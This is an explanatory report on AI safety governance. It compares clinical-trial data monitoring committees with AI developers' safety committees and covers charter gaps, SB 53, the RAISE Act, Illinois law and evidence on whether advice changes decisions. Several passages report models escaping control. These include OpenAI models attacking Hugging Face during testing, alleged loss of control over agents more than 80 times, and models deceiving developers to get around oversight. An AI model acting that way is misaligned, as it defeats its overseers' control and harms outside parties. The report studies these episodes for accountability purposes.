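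The committee then sends the sponsor a written recommendation. If it recommends a change, it should explain why but reveal only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. Some committees reveal even less. Under *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the protocol of a trial that tests stopping antibiotics, the monitoring committee tells the steering committee that runs the study only whether it recommends continuing. It recommended continuing in May 2023 and again in October 2025.

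### A stopping boundary in numbers

Early results fluctuate, so anyone who checks them often enough may find an impressive difference that is due to luck. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists. If they test the data three times during a trial and apply the 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 11%. A stopping boundary keeps that chance at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look.

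The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. It uses a score called *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by the standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* (Lew, Liang and Doros, 2015) works through an imagined trial with 192 patients, two interim analyses and a final one.

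| Patients with results | *z* needed to cross the boundary | Chance of so large a difference if the treatments are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.47 | 0.05% |
| 128 | 2.45 | 1.4% |
| 192 | 2.00 | 4.5% |

With equally spaced looks, each cut-off is the final one multiplied by √(*K*/*k*), where *K* is the planned number of looks and *k* is the number so far. At the first of three looks, the cut-off is about 2.00 × √3, or 3.47.

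Suppose the new drug is ahead after 64 patients, with a *z* of 2.2. That would be significant in a trial with a single test, where the threshold is 1.96, but here it is far short of the boundary. If *z* reaches 2.6 after 128 patients, it crosses the boundary. According to Lew and colleagues, a trial with four analyses needs only 1,024 patients, compared with 1,000 for a trial with one.

Crossing the boundary does not automatically stop the trial. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) write that these analyses should inform the committee's judgement but generally not bind it. They describe a Brazilian stroke trial that crossed its boundary after a quarter of the planned 690 patients. The monitoring and steering committees recommended stopping, and the investigators ended enrolment. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy, the risk of blood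 clots crossed a boundary, but the committee let the trial continue. According to DeMets and colleagues, it advised the steering committee to warn the participants, change the protocol to reduce the risk, and publish the clot data.

Committees can also doubt early results that favour a treatment. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, describes a leukaemia trial in which an extra course of chemotherapy seemed to help so much that the committee found the result implausible and advised continuing. The final analysis of 1,078 patients showed no benefit. If the committee had acted on the early figures, later patients might have been given a toxic treatment that didn't help them.

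Data monitoring committees usually accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and they may recommend stopping a trial for harm before the results reach any stopping boundary.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors increasingly prescribed two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats, and many believed the drugs would save lives. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored a trial of both drugs and a third, moricizine. DeMets and Friedman recount the monitoring committee's work meeting by meeting in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

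The committee first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The investigators had designed the trial to look for a benefit. The committee asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned, and added a boundary for harm, which its members did not then expect to need. The committee called this boundary "advisory" because it did not want to be bound by it.

In September 1988 the committee saw its first results, with the two groups labelled Drug X and Drug Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The members had chosen not to know which group was taking the placebo. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected over the trial. The committee made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

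The 19 deaths were among patients taking the active drugs, and the figures had crossed the boundary for harm.

But some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths. With the missing reports included, the count would have been 10 against 22, which was still worrying but inside the boundary. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for its decision would have weakened as soon as somebody checked it.

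In January 1989 the trial's data centre told the institute that the gap was growing. Institute staff saw the figures for each treatment on 13 February, and the committee learned of them in a conference call on 2 March. It asked for checks for mixed-up treatment codes and unreported deaths. By the time the committee met on 16 and 17 April, the checks had confirmed the figures. The investigators published them that August in their *Preliminary report* (1989).

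| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

A few of the 78 patients counted as deaths may have survived, though patients on the drugs fared far worse either way. The trade publication Pink Sheet quoted the steering committee's chairman as describing the same totals as "deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests" (*BRISTOL-MYERS' ENKAID, RIKER's TAMBOCOR WILL BE INDICATED ONLY FOR LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*).

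The committee recommended dropping both drugs. The institute learned of the recommendation the same day, the investigators the next day, and the drug regulators of the three countries involved immediately. The drugs' approved uses were soon restricted to life-threatening arrhythmias. The committee let the moricizine study continue because it had too few deaths to judge. In July 1991, the committee recommended stopping that study too. By then, 15 patients had died suddenly during their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with three on placebo.

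The institute's staff had seen the figures about nine weeks before the April meeting, so exclusive information cannot explain why the institute acted so quickly. The institute also had no drug to sell, and a manufacturer might have resisted more. The committee mainly helped by making the evidence convincing. DeMets and Friedman point out that if the trial had ended on weak evidence, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs. Getting stronger evidence meant that patients in the trial kept taking them while the committee checked.

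### When the sponsor hesitates or disagrees

Public examples of a sponsor rejecting its committee's advice outright are hard to find, partly because sponsors have little reason to announce it. Some sponsors have asked for a second opinion instead. According to DeMets and colleagues, committees often split when they vote on ending a trial, which leaves the sponsor in a difficult position. In three of their nine trials, a second committee gave its view before the final decision to stop. One was ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure drugs, in which patients on doxazosin were twice as likely to develop heart failure as patients on an older drug. A second opinion helps protect against a committee's mistakes, but patients stay on the treatment longer while the sponsor waits for it.

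In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which had seen newer data, objected. Within a day the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the objection public, warning that the company might have used outdated information. Later that week AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The difference was small, and nobody had advised stopping the trial. But the committee could challenge the announcement only because it knew the later results, and a public body was willing to publicize its objection.

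FDA's latest draft guidance leaves the final decision with the sponsor and does not require it to justify rejecting a committee's recommendation. In July 2026, FDA still listed the draft as not in effect, so the 2006 guidance it is meant to replace still applied. The draft recommends that sponsors inform FDA of every recommendation that concerns the product's safety, even if the side effects that prompted it are not serious.

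A sponsor may reject a committee's advice to stop a trial, but binding rules govern how it handles the evidence behind that advice. If the recommendation rests on a rise in serious, unexpected side effects, the sponsor must investigate, and it must report them to FDA if it finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. After the trial, FDA can ask for the committee's minutes and the data behind each interim analysis.

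Some trials add their own duty to respond to the monitoring committee's advice. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a bowel cancer trial, lets the steering committee make the final decision but requires it to notify the ethics committee if it departs from any part of that advice. The rule for British nuclear sites is similar, except that the regulator is notified instead of an ethics committee.

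### Could an AI safety committee work the same way?

A drug company agrees not to see interim results because seeing them could ruin the trial, and a ruined trial won't get the drug approved. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company is a principal that chooses to stay uninformed, so its best option is usually to follow its adviser, the committee. To overrule the committee with any confidence, the company would have to look at the data, which might ruin the trial it wanted to save. An AI developer has no such reason to stay uninformed, because its own engineers run the tests and need the results to repair the model. Its chief executive can therefore know as much as the safety committee.

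Outside evaluators could give a committee some exclusive information by writing tests and keeping them secret. Secrecy also has a scientific rationale, because the answers to a published test may be in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra. The evaluators could tell the developer only whether the model had passed. But a developer whose model failed would reasonably ask what went wrong, and each answer would reveal more of the test.

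Thresholds set in advance are easier for AI developers to copy. The heart trial's committee set its boundary for harm two years before it recommended stopping, when hardly anyone had a reason to argue about it. AI developers already set some thresholds in advance, such as OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels, but the developers can rewrite them. Trial sponsors can also amend their plans, though the FDA discourages unplanned changes that interim results may have influenced, unless the sponsor discusses them with the agency first. An AI developer could deposit its thresholds with an outside body before testing begins, so that someone would notice any later change.

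Most release decisions would require more than numbers, however. A data monitoring committee checks whether patients on one treatment are doing worse than patients on another, and it can count deaths. A committee reviewing an AI model has to consider several kinds of harm without a comparison group, and the worst harms may be too rare to show up in any test.

A gradual release would narrow the question. In short trials, a committee might meet too late to matter, so FDA suggests planned pauses before doctors raise the dose. A developer could similarly give a new model to 200 vetted companies for three months and agree beforehand to delay wider release if they report more than two serious security incidents. The committee could then count incidents, but the count would be less reliable than in a trial. Doctors follow every patient, while a developer may not notice the damage its model does,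 just as OpenAI at first missed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

The regulator is probably the hardest part to replace. A drug company that ignores its committee's warning still needs FDA's approval to sell the drug, and has to expect questions about the warning. Medical journals add some scrutiny, since *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks researchers to explain their interim analyses and stopping rules. FDA may read the committee's minutes only after the trial, too late to protect the patients in it, but the sponsor knows from the start that FDA may ask for them. OpenAI and Anthropic can release a model without approval like FDA's, so an executive who overrules a safety committee has less reason to worry about who will read its minutes.

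## What committee mandates leave out, and what the law makes companies disclose

A trial monitoring committee's charter settles most of its procedure in advance. AI developers have published much less about their own committees. The table shows how fully the published rules of seven bodies cover the ten charter questions. "Stated" means the rules contain a full answer, whether or not it is a good one. The SSC column is based on OpenAI's announcement of May 2024, when the committee could only advise.

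| Question | SSC, May 2024 | SAG | OpenAI's Expert Council | Google DeepMind's councils | British nuclear safety committees | US reactor safeguards committee | Trial monitoring committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger for a review | partly stated | stated | partly stated | partly stated | stated | stated | stated |
| 2. Appointment and removal | partly stated | partly stated | not stated | not stated | stated | partly stated | stated |
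| 3. Access to information | not stated | partly stated | not stated | partly stated | partly stated | partly stated | stated |
| 4. Staff and budget | partly stated | partly stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | partly stated | partly stated |
| 5. Form of the advice | not stated | partly stated | not stated | not stated | stated | stated | stated |
| 6. Deadline and waiting | partly stated | partly stated | not stated | partly stated | partly stated | partly stated | partly stated |
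| 7. Recipient | stated | stated | partly stated | partly stated | stated | stated | stated |
| 8. Duty to respond | not stated | partly stated | not stated | not stated | stated | partly stated | not stated |
| 9. Publication | partly stated | stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | stated | partly stated |
| 10. Bypassing the committee | not stated | partly stated | not stated | not stated | stated | partly stated | partly stated |

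OpenAI and Google DeepMind fully answer 4 of the 40 questions about their bodies, while the rules for the other three bodies fully answer 15 of 30. Several entries are judgement calls, but changing a few of them would not remove so large a difference. British operators and trial sponsors also write their own charters, which may answer some of the questions the rules leave open.

The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because regulators and legislators wrote most of the rules in the last three columns. British nuclear operators might have published just as little if nobody had required more. Nobody has fully answered the questions about staff and deadlines for any of the seven, so those gaps are not unique to AI.

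### The gaps that matter most

A committee that reviews "critical" decisions depends on someone noticing that a decision is critical, often the same person who wants to go ahead. Suppose a team gives an existing model a tool that lets it run programs on customers' computers. The team considers this a product update, while a safety researcher might consider it effectively a new model. If the charter covers only new models, the committee never hears of the change, even though everyone has followed the rules.

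Time matters more for a model release than for a drug trial. A trial can usually continue while its committee deliberates, but advice that arrives after a release comes too late to affect the decision. A part-time director who receives 200 pages on Friday for a launch on Tuesday can probably read them, but she doesn't have time to ask for another test and see the result.

A committee's recommendation can easily leave out dissent. If a committee of five votes 3–2 for release and reports only "we recommend release", the chief executive can't tell that two of his safety advisers were opposed, which he might well have wanted to know. At OpenAI, the SAG's chair decides the group's advice and does not have to mention the other members' views. A British nuclear operator has to send its regulator a full record of the discussion, so a serious disagreement should appear there.

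Only the British rules contain a full duty to respond. Trial sponsors have no such duty, but they have reasons to defer to their committees that an AI developer's chief executive lacks.

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and a committee whose reviews depend on releases has nothing to review in that period. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework applies to models the company uses internally, whereas its Frontier Governance Framework, written for Californian and European law, largely applies to models it deploys externally. The policy that California can enforce therefore covers less of what happens before release, which is when OpenAI's worst known incident took place.

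### Why companies leave so much out

Companies have good reason to keep test results confidential, but that reason hardly applies to the committee's procedures. An attacker would learn nothing useful from, for example, a rule that members get the results ten days before a launch.

A better excuse for not requiring a fixed ten-day review is that it could delay the repair of a dangerous flaw. But a company can write an exception for emergencies, as British nuclear operators may do with their regulator's approval.

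Inexperience probably explains much of what was missing in May 2024. OpenAI announced the SSC before the committee had done any work, and detailed rules written that week would have needed rewriting by autumn. That excuse is weaker now that the SAG is three years old, and it can't explain why OpenAI made some of its rules vaguer when it revised them in 2025, for instance by replacing monthly reports to the board with "visibility" for the SSC.

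It's also possible that the rules exist but aren't public. For example, the unpublished September 2024 resolution on the SSC's authority may answer half of the ten questions.

The suspicious explanation for a vague mandate is that it lets management ignore the committee without breaking a promise to it. Nobody needs to have planned this, because a lawyer who deletes a deadline the company might miss weakens the committee as much as an executive who deletes it for that purpose. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, so it is more useful to ask how much secrecy or speed the company would lose by filling a gap in the mandate. A duty to record dissent would sacrifice almost none of either, so a company that still refuses it has no innocent reason to do so.

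### What California's SB 53 requires

California turned some voluntary promises into legal duties with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*), which the governor signed in September 2025. A developer must publish and follow a safety framework if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

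The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. Three of them bear directly on committees:

- how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- which "internal governance practices" make sure that all of this happens

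The law does not require a safety committee, so a company whose chief executive decides alone could apparently comply by describing that arrangement. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so each developer has to judge when its use of a model becomes extensive.

How much detail the law requires remains unsettled. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the SAG in one sentence and the SSC in two. A company could argue that those three sentences satisfy the law, since they do describe an approach to internal governance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail among the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

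SB 53 has more force once a company has made a specific commitment in its framework. With each new model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the company has committed to having a committee review every major model, that review is one of the steps. Readers would then learn that the committee had met, though not what it advised. If the company skipped the review, it would be breaking its own framework, and California could penalise it.

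The law also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI might have had to explain why its board no longer needed a monthly safety report.

SB 53 presses a company to answer, in part, two of the ten charter questions: what triggers a review and what the company publishes. The law can also penalize a company for bypassing the committee if the company promised the review in its framework. The company can leave out who appoints the members, what information and staff they get, what form their advice takes, how long they have, who receives it and whether anyone must reply.

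Making a framework legally binding gives the company a reason to promise less in it. If the framework guarantees the committee ten working days before a release, the company breaks the law by releasing on the ninth, but it's hard to imagine what would violate a guarantee of "visibility". OpenAI wrote a separate framework for legal purposes that is weaker in several respects. This fits the incentive, although a company might also want a shorter compliance document for ordinary reasons.

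Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A company worried about secrets could therefore publish a committee's charter with a few lines redacted.

Assessments of internal use are not made public. A large developer sends summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, and California exempts them from its public records law. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules before passing it. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

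### A duty to answer employees

SB 53 requires companies to respond to employees who raise concerns, but not to committees. Every large developer must run an anonymous channel for staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must then update the person every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

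Members of the SAG probably count as such staff. If the chief executive ignored a member's warning, the member could raise it again through this channel and would be entitled to an answer, which the SAG itself can't demand. The directors would also hear about the warning. The channel covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

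The law protects outside advisers less than employees. The reporting channel is for employees, and lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections while amending the bill. A psychologist on OpenAI's Expert Council, for example, would have to rely on whatever her agreement with the company allows.

### Penalties and the first disputes

The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company the law covers, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and the publicity might hurt more than the fines, but a large developer won't postpone a launch because of the money alone.

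The first public accusations concerned promises that outsiders could check. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that raised cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described a September complaint from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. It could make this claim without an inside source because anyone can check whether a document has been published, but outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether a committee has met.

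Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injury if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not come from a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to make the law tougher, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

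California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The title page of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In response to his subpoenas, he says, OpenAI provided little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

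These are one side's claims at the start of a case. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, so if the case gets far enough, the attorney general may be able to learn what the committee knew about the earlier escapes. No disclosure rule has made that information public so far.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's law closely. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the act, lists the same ten items as California's law but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. A framework that describes two committees in three sentences would be harder to defend under that wording. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office must agree to any alternative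 to the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries.

That office may matter more than the wording. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that it can write its own rules. It could perhaps use that power to define "in detail" for internal governance, for example by asking companies who may overrule a safety committee and whether that person must give reasons. Until it does, the RAISE Act pushes companies to answer the same few charter questions as SB 53. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

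Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the framework and audit duties. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation, according to Latham & Watkins.

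An auditor could be the first outsider with a reason to ask for a safety committee's records. If a framework promises that the committee will receive every Capabilities Report five days before a release, the auditor can pick four releases and ask when the committee received each report. If the framework promises only that the committee will be "informed as appropriate", the auditor has no standard to check those dates against. Audits would make precise promises more credible, but companies could still choose to make vague ones.

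### Documents for investors and a possible federal law

Documents for investors can leave the same questions open. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, does not name anyone who can stop a release, so investors have to look for this information in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The state laws may not last in their present form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal agency that could block models could clearly use advice from a company's own safety committee that the chief executive had rejected, but it would need a rule like Britain's to be sure of receiving it.

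## Why outsiders can rarely tell whether the advice mattered

Outsiders see what a company did, but to judge whether advice mattered, they would also need to know what it would have done without the advice. Even a regulator that received every rejected recommendation would have to work out whether the accepted ones had changed anything.

Suppose a developer launches a model in April after its safety committee asked for more tests. The committee delayed the launch by a month if the chief executive had planned it for March, but not if the engineers needed that month anyway to finish the billing system. Outsiders would read the same announcement in both cases. Drug trials use a placebo group to estimate what would have happened without the drug, but nobody can run the same company twice, once with a committee and once without.

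The acceptance rate is easy to calculate if a company publishes the advice, but it doesn't measure how many decisions the advice changed. Suppose two committees each make ten recommendations in a year. Management adopts all ten from the first committee, but had planned every one of them before the committee met. It adopts five from the second, and each of the five reverses a decision. The first committee has an acceptance rate of 100% and changed no decisions, while the second has a rate of 50% and changed five. A company that wanted a perfect rate could get one by showing the committee only finished plans.

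The rate also counts a new sentence in a user manual the same as a cancelled launch. It counts rejected advice as having no effect, though it may have had some. For example, a board that refuses a three-month delay but agrees to three weeks has rejected the recommendation but still changed the date. For these reasons, it is hard to judge how much the advice of OpenAI's committee mattered in 2024, when the company adopted it in all five areas, especially as some of the work was already under way.

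### What silence is worth

Much of a committee's influence or weakness takes effect before it votes. An adviser who wants to delay a model but expects to lose the argument may ask for a warning label instead. If the company agrees, the record shows only a successful recommendation. At a company with a strong committee, engineers may drop a risky feature because they expect the committee to object. The minutes then show no objections, just as they would if a timid committee had approved everything. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this difficulty in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions, meaning that people with influence often don't have to use it because others adjust to them in advance.

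An outsider learns little from a committee's silence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 companies have effective safety committees and 100 have ineffective ones. Over a year, 90 of the effective committees and 95 of the ineffective ones give no public sign of having opposed or changed any decision. An outsider looking at one of these 185 silent committees should lower their estimate of the chance that it is effective from 50% to 90/185, or about 49%. Ten silent years, if each were independent of the others, would lower it only to about 37%.

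If every company had to publish the advice it rejects, silence would mean that no rejection has appeared. With invented inputs again, silence might still be 90% likely with an effective committee, because its company mostly follows the advice. It might be only 30% likely with an ineffective committee if that committee objects often and the company ignores it. The chance that a silent committee is effective then rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

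That is a big improvement, but it depends on how the ineffective committees fail. A committee that never objects has no rejected advice for the company to publish. If silence is 95% likely with such a committee, the estimate returns to 49%, and if the two kinds of failure are equally common, it is 59%. A duty to publish rejected advice would therefore expose a company that ignores its advisers, but not advisers who have stopped objecting. To identify those advisers, readers would also need the accepted advice and some record of what the company had planned before it asked.

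### Committees for show, and committees that work quietly

Sociologists have long suspected that many such bodies exist mainly for appearances. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures that people around them consider proper, whether or not those structures help with the work, and then keep them separate from the work. They called this decoupling. Schools were one of their main examples, because a school carefully checks who is certified to teach but seldom checks what happens in the classroom.

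Meyer and Rowan offered mostly theory. James Westphal and Edward Zajac later tested the idea on 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. In their 1994 study, a substantial number of companies adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives, which were supposed to tie pay to results, and then made little or no use of them. This was more common at companies with powerful chief executives and at those that had been performing badly. In 2001 they reported a similar pattern in share buybacks. Some companies announced buybacks and then didn't carry them out, again more often where the chief executive had power over the board.

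These results should worry anyone who relies on a developer's announcement of a safety committee. But Westphal and Zajac could compare promises with later payments because incentive plans and buybacks leave public records of both. With an AI developer's committee, usually only the promise is public. Critics can point out that the company announced the committee during a scandal, as OpenAI did in May 2024, but a scandal may also convince a company that it needs advice.

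There is also decent evidence for the opposite view, that people without formal power change decisions in ways nobody writes down. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly used three decades of data from 708 American workplaces to see which diversity measures were followed by more women and Black employees in management. Training for managers did little. The broadest gains came where the employer had made somebody responsible, such as a committee or a full-time diversity manager. These committees usually can't promote anyone, so they presumably worked by asking questions and following up.

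The three researchers could detect this without the committees' minutes because large employers had to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government every year. Nobody collects a comparable yearly figure on how safe an AI developer's decisions are, so this method would miss a quiet, useful committee at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The two theories are therefore hard to tell apart in AI. Each is probably true of some committees, or of the same committee in different years.

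### Advice to the FDA

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration are easier to study, because they meet in public and vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that it departed from its committees' recommendations in 22% of cases between 2008 and 2015. Joseph Daval and colleagues later studied 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's decision matched 88% of them. The agency approved the drug after 97% of the votes in favour of a new drug, but rejected it after only about two-thirds of the votes against.

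The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed 97% of its advisory committees' votes for approval but only two-thirds of their votes against. The gap between those figures is more informative than the overall rate of agreement. When a committee and the agency agree, they may simply have read the same data and reached the same conclusion. When the agency approves a drug that the committee opposed, the advice clearly failed to persuade it. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers voted that the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good enough evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, by a faster route that it had not asked the committee about, and three advisers resigned.

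Evidence that advice succeeded is harder to get, but the FDA helps by publishing its staff's written views before each committee meeting. In 2022 the staff were sceptical about a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and the committee voted 6–4 that the evidence was insufficient. At a second meeting in September the staff were still sceptical, but the committee voted 7–2 in the drug's favour, and the agency approved it that month. An outsider can see that the agency's decision matched the committee's advice despite the staff's doubts. This doesn't prove that the advice mattered, because a senior official had already hinted at the second meeting that the agency could be flexible. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2024 after a larger trial failed, so if the advice did matter, it may have made the decision worse.

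### Meta's answers to its Oversight Board

Among technology companies, Meta has the best public record of how it responds to advice. Its Oversight Board can overrule it on individual posts, but the board's recommendations about rules and enforcement are not binding. Meta must answer them publicly within 60 days. By 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had carried out or reported progress on roughly three-quarters.

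That figure has the weaknesses of any acceptance rate, as the board's own tracking shows. One category covers recommendations that Meta says it has implemented or already follows, but for which it has published no evidence. Recommending something Meta already does is harmless, like the recommendations that gave the imaginary committee its ten out of ten. A recommendation can also count as "progress" for years.

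Outsiders can sometimes trace what followed a recommendation. Meta's Oversight Board recommended that the company warn users before punishing them for certain posts and let them delete the post themselves. Meta introduced such warnings, and the board reported that over twelve weeks in 2023 they covered more than 100 million posts, with users deleting their posts more than 20% of the time. Meta might have thought of this by itself, but the recommendation came first, and a measurable change in users' behavior followed. Few safety committees at AI developers have comparable evidence that their advice mattered.

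The count also leaves out decisions Meta never sent to the board. In January 2025 the company made some of its biggest policy changes in years when it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It could have asked the board for an advisory opinion but didn't, so there was no advice to reject and the changes couldn't lower the acceptance rate.

Suzanne Nossel, who joined Meta's Oversight Board in 2021, discusses what the board's experience means for AI in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, published by Just Security in September 2026. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. Meta made a similar but fairly weak commitment when it agreed to answer the board's recommendations within 60 days, before it knew which ones it would dislike.

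Two other members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), made a related case that summer in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They urged AI companies to create independent bodies that publish reasoned opinions, and criticised Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as nearly opaque. Members of a board naturally think well of its methods, but they have a point about publishing reasons, because a published opinion lets readers check whether the company responded to its reasoning or only to its conclusion. This check works less well for an unreleased model's hacking abilities than for a deleted post that anyone can look at.

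### Testimony, leaks and scorecards

At AI developers, most of the evidence so far has come out by accident. Kolter counted his committee's requests for delay because a lawyer asked him under oath. Similarly, Boeing's board papers became public through a lawsuit, and the objections of Axon's advisers became public when they resigned. This evidence is skewed toward disputes, since people rarely sue over good advice that a company quietly followed.

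Leaks have the same bias, and the people who supply them usually take a side in the dispute. Official answers can be worse. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complained that lawmakers who write to AI developers get replies that company employees soon disavow. He wants the US government to give outside evaluators secure access to the laboratories before and after incidents.

Scorecards are more systematic. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers on governance and other matters. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic ranked first of seven companies with a C+, and OpenAI received a C. Part of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that the companies fill in. In its published answers (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI named the outside groups that tested its o3 model, including METR and the British and American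 AI safety institutes, and said that these groups received early versions as well as the final candidates.

Readers can check that answer because the testers are outside OpenAI and publish their own reports, but they would have no such way to check an answer about how often the chief executive follows the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A panel could reward the company for having the group, describing it clearly and promising to document its advice without knowing what effect the advice had.

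Graders can refuse to reward vagueness. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the university's research centre on large AI models, gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data because the paragraph the company supplied named only broad sources, such as public websites and users. Under a similar rule for committees, a company would get no points for "visibility" or "oversight" unless it stated what happens when the committee objects. It would also be easy to add a survey question asking how many times in the past year the committee advised against a release that then went ahead. Companies could lie or decline to answer, but a number is harder to make vague or misleading than a description, and a later lawsuit could expose a false one.

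### Assessors with access to the company

In 2025, outside researchers began to see some of the internal criticism. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its risk report and a review of it by one of its own teams. METR could compare the internal critics' views with what the company published, which outsiders can almost never do.

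The next round was even better documented. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Among other problems, a staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR then published two reviews. One covered the report as METR had received it. The other, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make and included an appendix on the differences.

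This is close to what an outsider needs, a dated record of the company's position before the advice and another from afterwards. It shows that criticism could change the wording of a report, but not whether it could change a launch, because the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on the market.

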